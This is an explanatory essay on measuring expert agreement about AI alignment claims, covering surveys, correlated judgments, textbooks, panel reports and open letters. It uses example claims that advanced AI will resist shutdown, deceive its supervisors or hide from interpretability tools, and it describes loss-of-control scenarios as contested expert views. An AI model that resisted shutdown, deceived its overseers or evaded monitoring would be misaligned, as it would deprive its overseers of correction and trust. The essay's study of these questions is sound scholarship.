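# Measuring Expert Agreement on AI Alignment Claims

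## What it means for experts to agree

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, and the field that studies it. An alignment researcher is someone who works mainly on alignment or the safety of advanced AI. Some work for the companies that build the largest AI models, others for universities, government institutes and non-profit groups. They study what goals a system learns in training, whether it behaves the same way when nobody is checking, and how people could correct it if it went wrong.

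People who write textbooks, courses and open letters often say that alignment researchers agree on something, and an outsider can seldom tell how the writers know. People close to the field seem unsure too. In June 2026 the research group CaML polled readers of an online forum on a set of contested questions. Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward (2026) wrote in *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* that the people they talked to often had very different intuitions about where the alignment community stands. Most members of a group can even be wrong about what most members privately think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, so asking one well-connected insider is a poor way to measure agreement.

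Three examples show the kind of claim experts might agree on. The first is that advanced AI will tend to seek self-preservation, since a system that has been switched off cannot pursue any goal. The second is that current research is on track to solve alignment. The third is that a deceptive AI will be able to hide from interpretability tools, which researchers use to try to work out what a model is doing from the numbers inside it.

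### Four missing parts

"Experts agree" is an unfinished sentence. To finish it one has to fix the claim, the population, the degree of acceptance and the date.

The claim needs a precise meaning because ordinary words can be read in different ways. "Advanced AI will tend to seek self-preservation" could mean that nearly every capable system will resist shutdown, or only that some will after some kinds of training, and a careful person might accept the weaker reading and reject the stronger. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), cites the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo as a warning. By one scholar's account, the delegates produced a common document largely by leaving phrases such as "family planning" and "reproductive rights" open to different readings, which let them act as if they agreed. Words such as "solve" and "deceptive" are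 just as open to interpretation.

People who work on alignment full time are a different group from AI researchers at large. The technology company AE Studio surveyed alignment researchers and reported in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that they generally did not believe current research was on track to solve alignment. This finding applies to the alignment researchers who answered, not to everyone who builds AI.

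It makes more sense to say there is a consensus when a large majority of a stated expert population accepts a stated claim than to require unanimity. The philosopher Aviezer Tucker reserves the word for experts who agree without any dissent. Miller thinks this is far too strict, because there is a consensus that HIV causes AIDS even though a few scientists deny it. He also points out that if each of 100 people has a 95 percent chance of believing something, the chance that all 100 believe it is close to zero, while the chance that more than 90 do is close to one. Whether a "large" majority starts at 75 or 90 percent is a convention, so reports should give the percentage whenever they use the word "consensus".

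What expert agreement means depends on when the experts were asked and what period the claim covers. CaML's second round of polls, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies II*, gave respondents a default time frame for every forward-looking statement. The phrase "current research" is even harder to pin down, because it refers to different work each year.

A complete statement of expert agreement is awkward but checkable, as in this example with invented numbers: "In March 2026, 80 percent of the people who had published on alignment in the previous two years agreed that most AI systems able to plan over months will resist shutdown unless their developers prevent it."

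### Belief, endorsement and acceptance

In the simplest case, an expert agrees with a claim by privately believing it. Experts can also agree by publicly endorsing a claim, and they can do one without the other. In 1956 the US National Academy of Sciences published a report on the biological effects of atomic radiation. The leading geneticists who drafted it disagreed seriously about what doses were safe, but they hid this in the report. Miller, drawing on the historian John Beatty, says they did so because they feared that physicists would claim the subject if geneticists looked divided, and because they doubted that the public could cope with scientific uncertainty.

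Something milder can happen in a questionnaire. A commenter under *Existential risk from AI survey results* remembered feeling uneasy about giving their genuine probabilities in an August 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers. The commenter had also noticed giving lower probabilities than usual for transformative AI arriving soon when talking to people who might be put off by high ones. This is one person's recollection and doesn't show how common the habit is, but it does show that answering a survey is, in a small way, a public act.

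Scientists also accept claims for the sake of working together. To accept a claim is to take it for granted in one's reasoning, with or without believing it. Some eighteenth-century scientists who calculated with "caloric", a supposed fluid of heat, thought the fluid was real, while others treated it as a handy device, and they could still use each other's results. A test for shutdown resistance would have no point if models didn't resist, so an alignment researcher who designs one may assume that they will. Miller regards scientific consensus as joint acceptance of this kind, in which members let a claim stand as the group's position. This may describe well how a science works, but an outsider who asks whether AI will seek self-preservation wants to know what the researchers think is true, and their working assumptions are a poor guide to that.

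Experts can agree on a policy but disagree about the reasons for it. Two researchers may both want outside testing before a company releases a model, one because she fears losing control of it and the other because he expects criminals to misuse it. Counting both as believers in loss of control would misrepresent the second researcher's view.

### Why agreement counts as evidence

A theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 gives the classic reason for an outsider to care how many experts hold a view. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, independently of the others. Under those conditions, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches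 certainty. For example, if each member is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 75 percent of the time in a group of 11 and about 98 percent of the time in a group of 101.

How much expert agreement shows depends on how independent the experts' judgments are. People who have never met can still make the same mistakes if they rely on the same evidence or learned the same concepts and methods, so a secret ballot prevents copying but does not guarantee independence. If most alignment researchers base their view of self-preservation on the same dozen experiments with present-day models, they will mostly be right if those experiments are a good guide to later systems and mostly wrong if they are not. In the second case, polling a thousand researchers instead of fifty will not help. *Odds Law* (2026), a paper on how groups solve hard problems, proves the general result that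 as a group grows, the chance that its majority is wrong approaches the chance that shared influences have made its members more likely to be wrong than right.

One can put a number on the loss. Take n judgements, each with variance v, and let r be the average correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m fully independent judgements it would be v/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number of independent judges:

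m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With 100 experts and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9, and the effective number is about 9. The average of their judgments is therefore about as steady as the average of nine independent judgments. Recruiting more experts barely helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which here is 10. Clemen and Winkler (1985) analysed estimates with correlated errors in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* and noted that the upper limits tend to be remarkably low.

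| Experts asked | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 6.3 | 2.9 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9.2 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

Studies of correlation between experts help show which column is realistic. *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, by the psychologists Broomell and Budescu, cites a study in which thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast the number of pages it would sell. Their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies it cites found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. These figures overstate how redundant experts are, because redundancy comes from correlation between their errors, and good forecasters also correlate partly because they are all following the truth.

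Measuring the correlation between judges' errors requires known answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine AI models from seven families label how pairs of sentences relate, then compared their labels with the majority verdict of a hundred human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time, whereas independent judges of the same ability would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Nobody can run this check on claims about future AI until the outcomes are known. The 0.1 in the worked example is therefore only an illustration, and I suspect the correlation is higher in most fields where it has been measured.

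The effective number of nine should not be used as the jury size in Condorcet's theorem, because it measures how much separate information a group holds, and the chance that the group's majority is right depends on more than that. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026) gives a simple counterexample in which, with probability r, everyone copies a single common vote, and otherwise everyone votes independently. If 101 members are each right 60 percent of the time and r is 0.1, the majority is right about 94 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for nine independent members. Other patterns of dependence with the same average correlation give other results, a point that *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) also makes.

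### When consensus signals knowledge

Philosophers have approached the same worry without the algebra, by asking what else could explain an agreement. In *Our Knowledge of the Past*, which Godfrey (2025) quotes at length in *How to Recognize a Trustworthy Consensus*, Tucker argues that the consensus must be uncoerced and the group must be large and so mixed that no common interest or bias accounts for it. Darwinian evolution meets this standard because religious and secular people of many backgrounds accept it, whereas creationists are nearly all biblical fundamentalists. Small groups fail the test because, as Tucker notes, four agreeing scientists may be a professor, her assistant, a former student and a colleague who needs her vote for tenure. Hundreds of people in scattered institutions are usually enough. When only a handful of people are competent to judge a question, they may well know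 the answer, but an outsider cannot rely on their agreement and has to follow their reasoning.

Agreement among alignment researchers is weaker evidence than it would be if they had formed their views independently. The field is young, and many of its members took the same introductory courses, learned from the same few mentors and read the same online forums. A small number of companies and philanthropic funders also pay for much of the work. Agreement is even weaker evidence for the claim about hiding from interpretability tools, because few people have studied it closely. If forty specialists voted 36 to 4 on that claim, their arguments would deserve more attention than the vote count.

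Miller doubts that even a large, mixed group is protected from shared error, since different biases can favor the same conclusion. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Three largely unrelated pressures supported this view. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the bacterial theory, accepted physiology suggested that the stomach was too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies had little reason to support a theory that meant a one-time cure.

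So Miller also requires that the experts mean the same thing by their terms and share standards of evidence, that different kinds of evidence seem to support the same conclusion, and that the group be socially diverse. He defends the diversity requirement by imagining that several kinds of studies all found passive smoking harmless, and that tobacco companies turned out to have funded every one. The evidence would look as varied as before, but most people would stop trusting it.

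This might apply to the question of whether alignment research is on track. A researcher whose grant depends on the alignment problem staying open has a reason to call it unsolved, and an AI company has a reason to call it manageable. If company staff, academics and grant-funded researchers all gave the same answer, funding would be a weaker explanation for their agreement. Researchers can check this with a survey only if it records who funds each respondent's work.

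The demand for shared meanings applies more directly to surveys. The philosopher Steve Fuller calls agreement among people in a poll "accidental", because each person may have their own reason for an answer and interpret the question in their own way, and a pollster can shift the result by rephrasing it. Miller replies that scientists need not share a whole interpretation, since physicists disagree about what quantum mechanics means and still use the same mathematics. Alignment researchers have less in common of this kind. They share the mathematics of machine learning, but it does not settle when a model counts as deceptive. Fuller's objection is therefore a serious one in this field, but it is a reason to word questions carefully and test them rather than to stop asking them.

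Finnur Dellsén argues in *Consensus versus Unanimity* that a little dissent can make a consensus more convincing. Imagine an outsider who knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory, and who thinks there is a 1 percent chance that the other 49 simply followed the majority instead of judging for themselves. If the theory is true, each independent expert has a 90 percent chance of accepting it, so all 49 would do so less than 1 percent of the time. Unanimity therefore makes it much more likely that the 49 were followers, whose acceptance adds no information. With these numbers, 95 acceptances support the theory most, and 100 support it about as much as 86. The numbers are invented, and Dellsén excludes questions that experts could hardly get wrong, such as whether the Earth is round, but few alignment claims are of that kind. If all 15 researchers on a panel backed an alignment claim,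 it would be worth asking who chose the panel.

### Some survey terms

A sampling frame is the list from which a survey's organisers choose people to invite. Nobody has a register of all alignment researchers, so the organisers might use a list of people who have published certain papers, work at certain organisations or belong to a mailing list. Each of these lists leaves out some researchers.

The response rate is the share of invited people who answered, but organisers can count answers in different ways. If they invite 500 people, 120 start, 90 finish and 80 give usable answers, the rate is 24, 18 or 16 percent. A low rate skews the results when the people who answer differ in opinion from those who do not, which statisticians call nonresponse bias. Researchers alarmed about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it, or less likely because they are too busy.

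An agreement scale offers ordered answers, typically from "strongly disagree" through a neutral middle to "strongly agree". Researchers must then choose what to report. If 30 percent strongly agree with a claim and 40 percent somewhat agree, one researcher can write that 70 percent accept it and another that fewer than a third are firmly convinced. Several indices combine all the answers into one score.

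A closed question has fixed answers, as in "Advanced AI will tend to seek self-preservation: agree or disagree?", and the replies are easy to count. An open question, such as "What would an advanced AI do if someone tried to switch it off?", lets people answer in their own words. These replies take far longer to sort, but they can reveal that two people who both ticked "agree" on the closed question had quite different AI systems in mind.

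## Textbooks, courses and expert reports as evidence of agreement

Most people first encounter the claims of AI alignment in a textbook, an online course or a report by a panel of experts. The authors usually know the field well, so readers reasonably assume that an unqualified statement in such a text reflects what researchers generally think. But textbook authors seldom poll their colleagues. They estimate the field's opinion from what they have read and whom they know, and several common teaching habits make the field look more settled than it is.

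### How a chapter overstates agreement

Suppose researchers have published 30 papers on whether advanced AI will resist being switched off. Eighteen conclude that it will after certain kinds of training, seven doubt it and five reach no conclusion. A textbook author with two pages for the topic presents the clearest version of the majority view and cites three of the eighteen papers. To keep the text simple for beginners, she leaves out the condition about training and writes that "advanced AI will tend to resist shutdown". A student learns this claim and has no reason to look for the seven papers that doubt it. Five years later, the student repeats it in the introduction to a paper and cites the textbook. A count of texts that state the claim would now be higher, without any new evidence about AI.

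Experts can leave out contrary evidence without being dishonest. In the lecture *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a researcher on children's language problems recalls citing, in talk after talk, the same three twin studies, which all pointed to a strong genetic component. For a year or two, the researcher left out a 2005 study that had found something very different, despite knowing it well and having worked with its authors, and noticed the omission only when checking the literature for a review article.

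The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) that scientists rewrite their textbooks after they change their basic theory, and that the new books mention earlier work only where it can be presented as a contribution to the present view. The books leave out old disputes, so the history looks like a steady accumulation of facts. One of his examples is John Dalton, who came to his atomic theory from meteorology, through questions about how gases mix and dissolve in water, although in hindsight he seems to have been looking for the laws of chemical combination all along. Kuhn added that students accept theories on the authority of teacher and text because they cannot weigh the evidence themselves.

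Kuhn was writing about sciences that had already settled on a theory. Alignment textbooks were written before researchers in the field had done so. The disputes they hide may therefore still be going on, rather than having ended two centuries ago like some of those left out of chemistry textbooks.

### A belief that grew by citation

The neurologist Steven Greenberg measured this process for a single medical claim in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (2009). The claim is that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β amyloid, a protein known for its role in Alzheimer's disease, and are injured by it. Greenberg screened 766 papers and found 242 that discussed the relevant molecules. He then collected every statement in them about the claim, along with all 675 citations behind those statements, and marked each citation as supportive,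 neutral or critical. A second investigator checked 17 percent of the papers, including every one with original data.

Only ten of the papers that mattered most to the question contained original data on it. Four, all from the same laboratory, supported the claim, and the other six weakened or refuted it. Three of those six came from independent laboratories, which had examined 35 patients in total. They found no affected muscle fibres in 28 patients and five or fewer in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Even so, 94 percent of the 214 citations to original data went to the four supportive papers. The laboratory that produced those four had also published some of the critical papers, one of which it never cited again.

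The claim spread mostly through review articles. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, forty citation chains lead back to those experiments, though nobody has run a new one. In Greenberg's network, 95 percent of all chains passed through four reviews by one research group. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive chains grew 777-fold to 220,553. By 2007 there were 21 critical citations and 28 critical chains. Other authors had ignored the critical data rather than rebutting them.

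The laboratory had first suggested that the protein deposits "may represent early changes" in the disease, but later authors cited that paper when stating as fact that the deposits come first. Of the 37 citations given for this claim, nine were to papers that contained no statement about timing. Greenberg also obtained nine funded grant proposals that relied on the belief, and found biased or unfounded citation in eight.

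Greenberg ran no experiments on the disease, so his study explains how the belief gained authority but not whether it is false. He also chose the case, which may be extreme. *Selective citation in scientific literature* found a milder bias in research on the chemical bisphenol A, where papers reporting harm were 1.5 times as likely to be cited as papers reporting none. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* applied Greenberg's method to a type of lung surgery. It found that believers frequently cited one another, while a paper that questioned whether the operation worked received only two citations. The strength of the effect evidently varies, but anyone who measures agreement by counting papers, as climate researchers have done, has to ask how many of the papers contain a new judgment.

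### What alignment students read

BlueDot Impact runs some of the most widely taken courses in the field. It reports on the page for *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour course, that it has trained more than 10,000 people since 2022, and it calls its courses the main entry point into AI safety. It lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the evaluation group METR among the places where its alumni work. Some students in this field therefore do go on to become authors. One former participant in the earlier *AI Alignment Course*, from AI Safety Fundamentals, called it their first real contact with the alignment problem and credited it with enabling their move from robotics to full-time alignment research.

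The organisers of the earlier course invited participants to evaluate and debate the ideas in weekly groups of about six, each led by someone who knew the field. But whoever picks the readings decides which ideas a group will debate. Experts at OpenAI and the University of Cambridge helped design the earlier curriculum, and local clubs anywhere could run it from the public version. Some readings also come from organisations that hire the graduates. A participant's notes on the 2025 course, also titled *Technical AI Safety*, mention work by Anthropic on poisoned training data and by METR on evaluating models.

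A teaching text can state the same claim more firmly in one place than in another. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) is a long review of the field, meant to be friendly to beginners. Its main text says that AI systems "may" try to gain control over resources and people if no solid safety constraints stop them, and it applies the same reasoning to self-preservation. The caption of a figure adapted from Wikipedia omits the condition about safety constraints and says that advanced systems "would be incentivized to seek power", so a student who remembers the figure will remember a stronger claim than the main text makes.

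The passage supports this idea, which the field calls instrumental convergence, with theoretical arguments, a mathematical proof about optimal behavior in certain idealised decision problems, and tests of language models' responses to prompts. It mentions nobody who finds the argument unconvincing. Philosophers have since objected that the leading defences of instrumental convergence do not establish a version strong enough to support predictions of catastrophe.

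Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, words the claim differently in his textbook *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). Clawdemy's *References*, the source list for an online lesson, quotes him as warning that without better ways to control AI "we face a number of risks", including deceptive or power-seeking tendencies. A reader could accept this statement about risk whether they put the chance of such tendencies at 5 percent or 90 percent. Counting Hendrycks and Ji as two authorities for "advanced AI will seek power" would therefore treat two different claims as one. The lesson is also a small instance of amplification, since its primary source is a single section of the textbook.

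Ji and colleagues write that misaligned systems may deliberately mislead the people supervising them, and that such behavior has already appeared in systems that use evolutionary algorithms. Their example is a population of simulated agents that came to reproduce more slowly during evaluation. Evolution can select for such a trait without any agent planning it, so the example does not support the word "deliberately". They also warn that some of the components they describe, which include a system's awareness of its own situation, remain speculative, but they don't say which ones.

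The four texts draw on the same few authors and sources, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among four independent opinions would be. For power-seeking, Ji and colleagues rely on papers by Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Joe Carlsmith. All three appear on MIT's *Week 4*, a reading list on ways that AI could cause harm, which also assigns an overview of catastrophic risks from Hendrycks's centre. The first chapter of Hendrycks's textbook has the same title as that overview. Richard Ngo designed the curriculum for an early version of the course that BlueDot later ran, and Ji and colleagues cite one of his essays for their central argument that the risks from misalignment are large.

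The AI Safety Atlas, a free textbook from the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, raises a related problem. It presents the field as one structured narrative in which each concept builds on earlier ones. This is a sensible way to teach, but a student who doubts an early premise has to doubt much of what follows, and most will not make that effort.

These texts have had less influence outside the field than their tone might suggest. Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and found that 63 percent had either never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it.

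### When a committee does the writing

An expert panel's report should avoid the weaknesses of a single author, since dozens of people read every draft. The best-known example is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Governments and observer organisations nominate its authors, outside experts and governments review the drafts, and government delegates approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

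The IPCC rates evidence and agreement separately, which few textbook authors do. Its 2010 guidance tells authors to rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement on it as low, medium or high. Authors use the two ratings to assign a level of confidence, from very low to very high. A separate scale ties words to probabilities, so that "very likely" means a chance of at least 90 percent. A panel using this scheme could warn readers that experts agree on a claim about future AI but have limited evidence for it. However, IPCC authors judge agreement from their own reading of the literature rather than by polling their colleagues, so distorted citation patterns could mislead them too.

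Michael Oppenheimer and colleagues argued in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007) that panels seeking agreed findings can leave out the uncertainties that matter most. The IPCC's 2007 assessment projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range excluded any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica, because scientists had no agreed way to model it. The summary stated the omission, but a reader who remembered only the numbers could easily have taken 59 centimetres for the worst case. Oppenheimer and colleagues wanted panels to describe the range of views among their members, including where they disagreed.

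*Masking Disagreement among Experts* (John Beatty, 2006) describes how geneticists hid their differences in their 1956 report on radiation. The report recommended a single limit for the public, an average of 10 roentgens to the reproductive organs by the age of 30. Readers that year could not have known whether the geneticists shared this estimate or had settled on it as a compromise. A committee may therefore leave out what its members dispute or publish a compromise, and in both cases the report looks unanimous.

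### The International AI Safety Report

Governments commissioned the closest thing AI has to an IPCC report after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, chairs it. A team of more than 30 writers drafted the second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Subject experts, a panel of nominees from over 30 countries and international bodies, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups reviewed the drafts, and the writers adopted the comments they thought appropriate. Unlike IPCC authors, the writers had full discretion over the content, so no government could remove text.

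This independence limits the report's use as a measure of agreement. The panel of nominees gave only technical feedback, and a disclaimer states that the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or the governments behind it. More than 100 experts contributed, but this does not mean that they all agree with every finding. In the first edition, Bengio (2025), *International AI Safety Report*, the contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, how dangerous it is and what would reduce the danger.

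The 2026 edition is most useful here on loss of control, because it describes the disagreement among experts rather than settling on a bland compromise. Loss of control means scenarios in which AI systems escape human control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on its likelihood "varies greatly". Some experts think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time, while others think human extinction is plausible. The report attributes the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

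However, it doesn't give proportions. "Some experts" and "others" could describe an evenly split field or one with a single doubter in twenty. The writers cite six works for the view that extinction is plausible and four for the view that such catastrophes are not, but these counts don't show how many people hold each view. The writers also don't separate alignment researchers from other experts. They write only that it "remains unclear" whether existing research directions will be enough to deal with misalignment, which is less pessimistic than what AE Studio found when it surveyed alignment researchers. The difference may be due to the populations, or to what a large and varied group of writers and reviewers could agree to publish.

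### The Singapore Consensus

Another international document, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), grew out of a conference in Singapore in April 2025. A planning committee of eight prepared a consultation draft from the International AI Safety Report and other lists of research priorities. More than 100 participants from 11 countries commented on the draft, in writing and in person, and the organisers revised it over several rounds to bring out "points of broad consensus among diverse researchers". Song, Xue and colleagues describe no vote in this process. They also say that different authors use key terms in incompatible ways, and they offer their own definitions only as a guide to the document.

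The consensus is about what to study. A researcher who thinks a deceptive AI is 2 percent likely and one who thinks it is 80 percent likely can both want better tests for deception. The document is good evidence that such tests have wide support, but almost no evidence of how many participants expect AI to be deceptive. The agreement is more impressive because the participants included people from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff are among the most pessimistic in the field, as well as from OpenAI, Meta and several governments. However, they are listed as contributors to the process, so some may disagree with particular lines.

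The organisers repeated the exercise in May 2026 with participants from 13 countries. In the resulting update, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) report "a high level of expert agreement on research priorities" but give no figure. They also write that there is "a broad expectation in the scientific community" that hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model will spread and cause disruption within months. The community may well expect this, but they cite no survey that readers could check.

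The safety report and the Singapore documents do not independently confirm each other, because some of the same people worked on both, as is natural in a small field. Four of the eight members of the 2025 Singapore planning committee, including Bengio, had been chair or senior advisers of the first safety report, and all eight returned for the 2026 committee. Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann helped write both series. Brian Tse and Kwan Yee Ng, who co-wrote the Ji review, also helped produce the Singapore documents, and Ng helped write the safety report.

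Committee findings on AI also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the safety report described the abilities needed for loss of control as rudimentary and confined to particular laboratory settings. By July, the Singapore document called abilities and behaviors that undermine control "a major challenge to safety testing in practice". Both statements can be true, but experts asked about the February wording in a December survey would be judging it in a different situation.

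### What these texts are good for

Most of this criticism would be unfair to textbooks as teaching tools. A textbook author's job is to teach the best-supported view, and beginners would learn very little if they met every objection to every claim on first reading. Kuhn himself thought that narrow, confident training helped make scientists good at solving problems. The problem arises when people treat what a textbook teaches as a measure of how many experts agree. For example, introductory economics books have long taught that a minimum wage reduces employment, while economists remain divided on the question.

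A widely used curriculum is excellent evidence of what newcomers have been told. It helps to know this before running a poll, because respondents who took the same course may agree with a sentence because it is familiar. The texts are also a good source of claims to test, and comparing their wording shows where a questionnaire must choose between "may", "would" and "will". A committee report adds wording that its writers were willing to publish after many informed people had objected to earlier versions.

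Reports of disagreement deserve more trust than reports of agreement, because a committee has obvious reasons to hide a split and fewer reasons to invent one. The statement that expert opinion on loss of control varies greatly is therefore decent evidence against a consensus among AI experts in general. Alignment researchers are a much smaller group, and they could still have a consensus. Textbooks and committee reports cannot show what percentage of them accept a claim, which requires surveying them individually or at least asking them to sign a statement.

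## Open letters and joint statements

In an open letter, unlike a textbook, each signer has personally put their name to a particular text, so the claim and the date are known. The population and the degree of acceptance are usually unknown, because organisers publish how many people signed but seldom know how many saw the text and almost never say how many refused.

### Counting signatures

Suppose S of a population's N members sign a statement. If nobody signs a text they reject, at least S/N of the population accepts it. The upper bound is 100 percent unless some members publicly object, because not signing doesn't show disagreement. People who didn't sign may have disagreed, but they may also have agreed and worried about their employer, or never opened the email.

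The share of people who sign a letter is the share who agree with it multiplied by the share of those people who sign. If 10 percent of a company's staff sign, it could be that everyone agrees and one in ten signed, that 40 percent agree and a quarter of them signed, or that 10 percent agree and all of them signed.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a good case because its signers belong to a fairly well-defined group, the employees of companies that build the most advanced AI models. They warned that AI companies may be close to automating AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing this work. The page listed 1,171 signers, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

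The share of employees who signed has to be calculated separately for each company. The GitHub user akrolsmir copied the public list on 28 July, when it had 1,134 names, and counted 533 signers at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which gives a lower bound of 533/5,300, or about 10 percent. The true figure for July is probably a little higher, because the company was hiring quickly and would have had fewer employees then.

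OpenAI's headcount is less certain. Palazzolo, in *OpenAI*, gave it as roughly 4,500 in July, which makes the bound 7 percent. But Fortune (2026) had used the same figure in March, when it reported a plan to grow to about 8,000, so the July figure may have been out of date. With 8,000 employees, the bound would be 4 percent. Google employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom don't build AI models, so a bound of about 0.1 percent for the whole company would be accurate but uninformative. Dividing all 1,171 signers by the combined staff of Anthropic and OpenAI gives 12 percent, but this is a mistake because nearly a quarter of the signers work somewhere else.

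At least a tenth of Anthropic's staff endorsed the text, and possibly nearly all of them agree with it. This range is very wide, and it covers the whole staff rather than alignment researchers. The signers include recruiters, a content producer and people who sell software to governments. If a company has 5,000 employees, 200 of them alignment researchers, and 500 employees sign, the lower bound on agreement for the whole company is 10 percent. The lower bound for the alignment researchers is 75 percent if 150 of them signed, but 5 percent if ten did.

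A better method would be to list alignment researchers at these companies without looking at the signatures, then check how many of them signed. The result would still be a lower bound, partly because 267 of the 1,134 signers on the copied list were anonymous and outsiders could not identify them.

The number of signatures also depends on when they are counted. The programmer Simon Willison quoted a count of 1,324 within a week of publication. Few people can have changed their minds about AI in that time, so most of the increase in signatures must come from the link reaching more people.

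### How wording buys breadth

An organiser who wants many signatures has a strong reason to remove wording that might put people off. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence stating that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Its signers include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a techyes news report, *Top AI researchers and CEOs warn against ‘risk of extinction’*, the sentence was kept to 22 words to avoid disagreement among signers.

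The statement contains no probability, cause or remedy, so people with very different estimates of the danger and different reasons for worrying could all sign it. The signatures are strong evidence that many prominent people take the danger seriously, but they don't show whether those people think advanced AI will seek self-preservation.

Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, had published a more demanding letter. It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. According to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*, well-known researchers such as Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the letter, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did.

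In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute went further and called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could proceed safely, along with strong public support. Applying the first condition would require measuring that consensus. The institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) lists six current employees of Anthropic, four of OpenAI and five of Google DeepMind among the signers, none of them from the corporate leadership.

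Nine months later, *Pacing the Frontier* had 533 signers at Anthropic and 330 at OpenAI. Wording does not explain the whole difference. Models had improved a lot, the companies had grown, different groups ran the two campaigns, and signing is easier when your chief executive has signed. Still, the requests were very different. The 2026 signers asked for the means to slow down if that became necessary, without asking anyone to slow down. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the text should ideally be uncontroversial. If he is right, a signature reveals little about the signer's views on more disputed questions.

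The signers' comments show that people with different views each count as one signature. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote on the page of *Pacing the Frontier* that people must coordinate to slow the race if they are to survive. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Headlines conveyed little of this difference. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) cited the petition in a story about a "chilling consensus" that the pace of progress may soon demand a slowdown, which is a stronger claim than the one the employees signed.

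A statement can also attract a broad group of signers by naming a common opponent. In November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning of the dangers, of weakening its safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that serves its own interests. They conclude that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". In *AISN #86*, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signers within a week.

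The text is strongly worded, yet its signers hold a remarkable range of views. They include Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks, the centre's director, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything" (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). One signer could object to anybody building such systems and another to one company controlling them. The text also makes several charges, so someone who accepted all but one had to endorse them all or not sign. A survey would let people respond to each charge separately.

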